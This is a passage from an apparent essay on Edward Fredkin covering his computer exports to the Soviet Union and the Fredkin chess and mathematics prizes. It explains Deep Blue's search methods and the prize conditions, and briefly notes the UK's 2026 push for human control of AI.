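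The British government's current proposal is much more definite. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) sets out Andy Burnham's call for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Fredkin would probably have approved of the checks but doubted that the aim was achievable. He might also have pointed out that the G20 doesn't include every country, Ecuador for example.

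### Selling computers to Moscow

Fredkin's dealings with the Soviet Union are the best evidence of how he approached international cooperation, though they were mostly about computers, information and the risk of war. He may have started going there because of McCarthy, who had learned Russian and visited regularly. Fredkin disliked having to travel through the state tourist agency, so he sent a survey to other Americans who had been there. A year later he and McCarthy attended an AI conference in the Soviet Union. Wolfram has a photograph of Fredkin there but gives no date, and doesn't mention any proposal for joint research.

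By 1984 Fredkin was trying to get personal computers into the Soviet Union, despite a Western embargo. According to Wolfram, during a visit to Moscow that year he wrote a five-page paper for both governments under the name "A Concerned Citizen, Planet Earth". In it he suggested that Ronald Reagan and Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, might discuss his plan when they met at the United Nations. He also raised the case of Andrei Sakharov, the dissident physicist, who was in internal exile and reportedly on hunger strike. Fredkin's idea was that the Soviets should get computers if they freed Sakharov.

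The American government took some notice. The Reagan Library has a file called "Fredkin Computer Exports to USSR", which includes a memo on a telephone call that Vice-President George H. W. Bush made to Sakharov's stepdaughter in August 1984. The memo mistakenly gives Fredkin a PhD. On 6 November, Evgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, ordered 100 personal computers from Fredkin's new export company and said the Academy hoped to order 10,000 more. The embargo was still causing trouble in 1985, although one of Fredkin's students had spent a summer working out which machines it allowed. Wolfram says that Fredkin eventually shipped at least some computers, adapted to display Cyrillic, but doesn't say how many. Mikhail Gorbachev let Sakharov return to Moscow in December 1986, but Wolfram doesn't connect this with the computers.

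Fredkin's own stories are the only source for how he persuaded the two governments. He said he told the Reagan administration that personal computers would break the Soviet state's "lock on the flow of information", which was so tight that the state controlled photocopiers. But he told an audience at the Kremlin that he wanted to make the world safer by balancing the technical abilities of East and West. He may have believed both, though Soviet officials would probably have disliked what he told Washington. He also had a financial interest, because he owned the company that would sell the computers.

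This was a salesman's approach to cooperation, giving each side its own reason to accept the same deal. It suits computer sales because the buyer can count the machines when they arrive. An agreement to hold back on AI would be harder to arrange this way, since each side would need a way to check that the other was holding back.

Fredkin's boldest Soviet story is about Ryad, the Soviet bloc's copy of IBM's System/360 computers. He told the Computer History Museum that he had "killed a 140,000 person enterprise" by discovering that its factories could make the big machines only in "toy quantities", which the people involved had hidden from their leaders. The planners shipped parts from several countries straight to the customer to plug together, whereas IBM spent six to eight weeks getting each machine's parts to work together. Fredkin advised the Soviets to buy foreign computers for the time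 being.

In the version Wolfram quotes, Fredkin lent his 40-page report to a friend who ran the Soviet space research institute, and the friend had it translated overnight. An official then classified the translation as secret, and Gorbachev read it and cancelled Ryad. This time 100,000 people lost their jobs. As with IBM's cancelled project, Fredkin is the only source for the link between his advice and the decision. But if he was right about the factories, the Soviet Union was in no position to win the race for AI that he had described to McCorduck.

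## What did the Fredkin Prize reward, and what did winning it show?

Fredkin thought people should carry on with AI because they couldn't stop it, and in the 1980s he put up money to encourage it. The Fredkin Prize for computer chess offered $100,000 for the first machine to beat the world champion, which a team at IBM won in 1997. He offered the same sum for a major mathematical discovery by a computer, but nobody ever claimed it.

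### A chessboard made of circuits

Fredkin had earlier come up with his own idea for a chess machine, which Wolfram describes as an array of circuits that would work through the possible moves. The array was eight by eight, like a chessboard, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *CHEOPS*. An array with a circuit for every square could look for all the legal moves at once, instead of one square at a time like an ordinary computer.

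John Moussouris and Richard Greenblatt developed the idea while Fredkin was away at Caltech. Greenblatt had written Mac Hack, which in 1967 became the first program to win a tournament chess game. With Jack Holloway, the two designed a machine called CHEOPS, the Chess-Oriented Processing System. It worked with a version of Mac Hack that examined every legal move, but it never played in a tournament. Ken Thompson and Joe Condon, who were building a rival machine at Bell Laboratories, thought the problem with CHEOPS was that it had no proper way to judge which of the positions it found were good.

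### Three stages

Fredkin's foundation put up the chess prize in 1980, and Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh administered it. The prize had three stages.

| Prize | Condition | Winning machine | Condition met |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | Reach a master's rating in tournament play | Belle | 1983 |
| $10,000 | Perform above a rating of 2500 over 25 consecutive games | Deep Thought | 1988 |
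| $100,000 | Beat the world champion in a regulation match | Deep Blue | 1997 |

Chess ratings predict results. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76%, counting a draw as half a win. An average tournament player has a rating of about 1500, and a master has at least 2200.

Thompson and Condon won the first stage with Belle. Wolfram dates their award to 1981, but the Chessprogramming wiki says Belle became a master in 1983. The later date is almost certainly right, because a January 1984 press release said they had "recently" received the $5,000.

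Five Carnegie Mellon students won the second stage: Thomas Anantharaman, Mike Browne, Murray Campbell, Feng-hsiung Hsu and Andreas Nowatzyk. Berliner (1989) reported in *Deep Thought Wins Fredkin Intermediate Prize* that their machine, Deep Thought, first attracted notice in May 1988, when it tied for second in a field of more than 20 masters. That November it tied for first in a California tournament, beating the Danish grandmaster Bent Larsen. On 17 December Hsu announced in AIList Digest (1988), a mailing list for AI researchers, that Deep Thought had met the condition with a performance rating of about 2660.

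Later accounts of this award differ. The Computer History Museum's *Embedding Software in Hardware* dates it to 1989 and gives the standard as "above 2400", while the Chessprogramming wiki says the prize was for reaching international master level. Hsu's message is better evidence, since he wrote it at the time and needed to know the rules. The United States Chess Federation still had to certify the games, so the formal award may have come in 1989.

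The different standards may be the same standard expressed on two rating scales. Hsu noted that American ratings ran 70 to 100 points higher than international ones, so an American 2500 was an international 2400 to 2430. The international federation requires 2400 for an international master and 2500 for a grandmaster. Deep Thought's American rating of 2660 was high enough for either title even after subtracting the difference.

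But it had played only three games against grandmasters by then, and had lost two of them. Its later results were more convincing. It had scored 50% in ten tournament games against grandmasters by the summer of 1990, according to *Gary K.Kasparov*, a web page about the world champion.

### How the machines chose a move

Chess machines of this period followed a design that the mathematician Claude Shannon outlined in 1949, which Hsu (1999) explains in *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips*. The machine lists its legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each one, then its own replies to those, which produces a tree of positions. It can't follow the tree to the end of the game, so it stops after a certain number of moves and scores each position it reached, usually in pawns. It then works backwards, assuming it will pick the highest score on its own turns and the opponent will pick the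 lowest.

Suppose the machine is comparing two moves. After the first, the opponent has three replies, which would leave the machine 1, 2 or 4 pawns ahead. The opponent would choose the first of these, so the move is worth 1. After the second move, the first reply the machine examines captures its queen and leaves it 9 pawns behind. This move can't be worth more than −9, whatever the other replies are, so the machine can skip them. Programmers call this alpha-beta pruning. It saves work without changing which move the machine chooses.

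If every position has 35 legal moves, looking six half-moves ahead (three by each side) leads to 35⁶, or about 1.8 billion, final positions. Pruning reduces this number most when the machine always examines the best move first. To show that its chosen move is worth a certain score, it must examine one move on each of its own turns and all 35 replies on each of the opponent's, which gives 35³, or 42,875, positions. To show that it can't do better, it must examine all 35 of its own moves each time but only one good reply to each, which gives another 42,875 positions. The two sets have one position in common, so the total is 85,749.

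Deep Blue, the IBM machine that followed Deep Thought, searched about 200 million positions a second. At that speed, the sums come out like this:

| Half-moves ahead | Without pruning | With ideal pruning |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.8 billion positions, 9 seconds | 85,749 positions, less than a thousandth of a second |
| 12 | 3.4 billion billion positions, about 535 years | 3.7 billion positions, 18 seconds |

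Deep Blue's ordinary search went about 12 half-moves deep. It had to search nearly 40 billion positions in the roughly three minutes it spent on each move, partly because no machine can always try the best move first. It also searched further ahead where stopping would be misleading. If a search ends just after a queen takes a pawn, the machine seems to have won a pawn, even if the opponent can take the queen next. Deep Blue therefore followed captures until the exchange was over, and it followed some forcing lines for about 40 half-moves.

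The speed came from 480 chess chips, controlled by 30 ordinary processors. Each chip could search 2 to 2.5 million positions a second, so together they could in theory have searched about a billion. Hsu says the whole system sustained 200 million.

### The matches with Kasparov

Deep Blue first played the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in Philadelphia in February 1996. It won the first game and the match was level after four, but Kasparov had found its weaknesses and won the last two games easily to take the match 4–2. Hsu blamed gaps in the machine's knowledge of chess, much as Thompson and Condon had with CHEOPS.

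For the rematch, the IBM team put more chess knowledge on the chips and made it possible to adjust how much each feature of a position counted, which they did between games. More work on the software could have made Deep Blue two to four times faster, but the team chose to improve its chess instead. Campbell told Scientific American that his own expertise had been enough only up to a point, and that the team then brought in grandmasters, especially Joel Benjamin.

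They played again in New York in May 1997. Kasparov won the first game, Deep Blue won the second, and the next three were draws. Deep Blue won the sixth and took the match 3.5–2.5, according to IBM's *Deep Blue*. Hsu, Campbell and Joseph Hoane received the $100,000 prize, which they split, on 29 July at an AI conference in Providence, Rhode Island. The money can't have been IBM's main reason for building the machine, since a team's eight years of work must have cost far more.

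The match was weak evidence that Deep Blue was the better player. Only three games had a winner, and Deep Blue won two of them, which could easily happen between equal players. The second stage of the prize was a better test of strength because it used 25 games. IBM retired Deep Blue after the match, so nobody could repeat the experiment. The doubt didn't matter for long, because chess programs kept improving and now play far better than any human.

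### What the victory showed about intelligence

Deep Blue's success supported Fredkin's belief that machines can do what thinking does, and it fitted his remark about flying without understanding feathers. In a *Science News* report on the prize, Peterson (1997) wrote that some early programmers had tried to copy how people play, by recognising patterns and considering only a few promising moves. They couldn't give their programs enough knowledge to avoid serious mistakes. Searching nearly every move worked much better, and Hans Berliner, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, called brute force "a practical way of doing things."

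Berliner also thought that something besides depth of search explained Deep Blue's play against Kasparov. The team's account supports him, since they chose to put knowledge ahead of speed. But Deep Blue hadn't worked out that chess knowledge itself. It came from people such as Benjamin, and the machine could apply it to billions of positions.

Hsu made much more modest claims than Fredkin about what such machines were. "Some people are apprehensive about what the future can bring," he said in the Los Angeles Times' *IBM Deep Blue Team Gets $100,000 Prize*. "But it's important to remember that a computer is a tool." Kasparov was more impressed and said he had seen "something similar to an artificial intellect".

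Hsu was right about Deep Blue, which only chose chess moves when people asked it to. His remark is less reassuring about machines in general, because a tool can do exactly what you tell it and still surprise you. He wrote that chess computers optimise precisely what their programmers tell them to, which sometimes produces strange play because "computers have no common sense". His team had to add chess knowledge that wasn't in any book. In chess a mistake of this kind loses a game, but it could do much more harm in a machine with wider responsibilities. Fredkin's fears were also about much more capable machines, so Deep Blue's harmlessness doesn't show that they were unfounded.

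A more serious objection to treating the match as a test of intelligence is that Deep Blue could only play chess. Its chips had the rules built into their circuits, whereas even a child who loses at chess can learn a new game in an afternoon. Its method didn't transfer well to other games either. Go has roughly 250 legal moves in a position, so looking six half-moves ahead means examining about 130,000 times as many positions as in chess. Go positions are also much harder to score. Peterson noted that, of the programs on show in Providence that week, the Go program was the furthest from championship level.

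The more general approach was already working in backgammon. Gerald Tesauro of IBM had written TD-Gammon, which learned by playing against itself and used a neural network instead of rules supplied by experts. Peterson wrote that this approach generally hadn't worked as well in games without chance, such as chess and Go. But in 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the leading professional Lee Sedol at Go by combining a tree search with neural networks that had learned partly from self-play. So machines could go well beyond chess, as Fredkin expected, but they needed to learn in addition to searching.

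### The mathematics prize

Fredkin's foundation announced the mathematics prize on 26 January 1984. It would go to a distinguished piece of mathematics in which a program had found some of the pivotal ideas by itself, provided they weren't already implicit in the program. Woody Bledsoe of the University of Texas led the committee that was to write the rules, which also included McCarthy and well-known mathematicians such as Paul Halmos. *Fredkin Prize for Computer Math Discovery* (Amarel, 1984) reports Bledsoe's hope that the prize would "have a good long-range effect on all of science".

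Soon afterwards the foundation asked the American Mathematical Society (AMS) to take over its awards for automated theorem proving. The main one became the Leibniz Prize, for a "substantial" theorem in whose proof "the computer played a major role". The AMS's *Automatic Theorem Proving Prizes* gives the terms:

- The result had to be good enough to compete for one of the society's established prizes "or even a Fields Medal", the best-known award in mathematics.
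- The proof had to be as sophisticated as those of classical theorems, such as the fundamental theorem of algebra, when they first appeared.
- The computer's role could not be "mere auxiliary". A new technique, an original definition or a suggestion for an interesting intermediate result would be enough.

The last condition would have ruled out the 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem, the most famous computer-assisted proof of the time, because mathematicians supplied the ideas and the computer checked a very large number of cases.

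Two smaller prizes did have winners. The Milestone Prize, for foundational work, went to Hao Wang in 1983, J. Alan Robinson in 1984 and Bledsoe himself in 1991. Robinson had invented resolution, a single rule of inference that a machine can apply repeatedly. The Current Prize, for promising research in progress, went to Lawrence Wos and Steven Winker in 1983 and to Robert Boyer and J Strother Moore in 1991.

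Nobody won the Leibniz Prize. The foundation withdrew its support after what Wolfram describes as its assets having "withered". Wolfram wonders whether some work done in the 1980s and 1990s with his own program, Mathematica, should have qualified. Most of it probably shouldn't have, since people who use such a program to do algebra normally supply the ideas themselves. A stronger candidate came in 1996, when a program at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s. The computer's role was certainly large enough, but the theorem wasn't important enough to merit a Fields Medal.

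A modern AI system that found its own proof of a major open conjecture would easily meet the terms of the Leibniz Prize. The theorem would be substantial if mathematicians had tried for decades to prove it and other important results depended on it. The system's role would be far more than auxiliary, since it would have supplied both the ideas and the calculations. The prize didn't require a proof that a computer could check step by step.

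The 1984 wording is harder to apply, because it excluded ideas that were already implicit in the program. This exclusion was meant for programs written by hand, where a programmer might include the key idea without noticing. Today's AI models learn from a great deal of human mathematics, so many of the techniques in such a proof might come from their training data. But human mathematicians learn from earlier work too, and the training data can't have contained the proof of an unsolved problem, so such a proof would deserve the prize on any reasonable reading.
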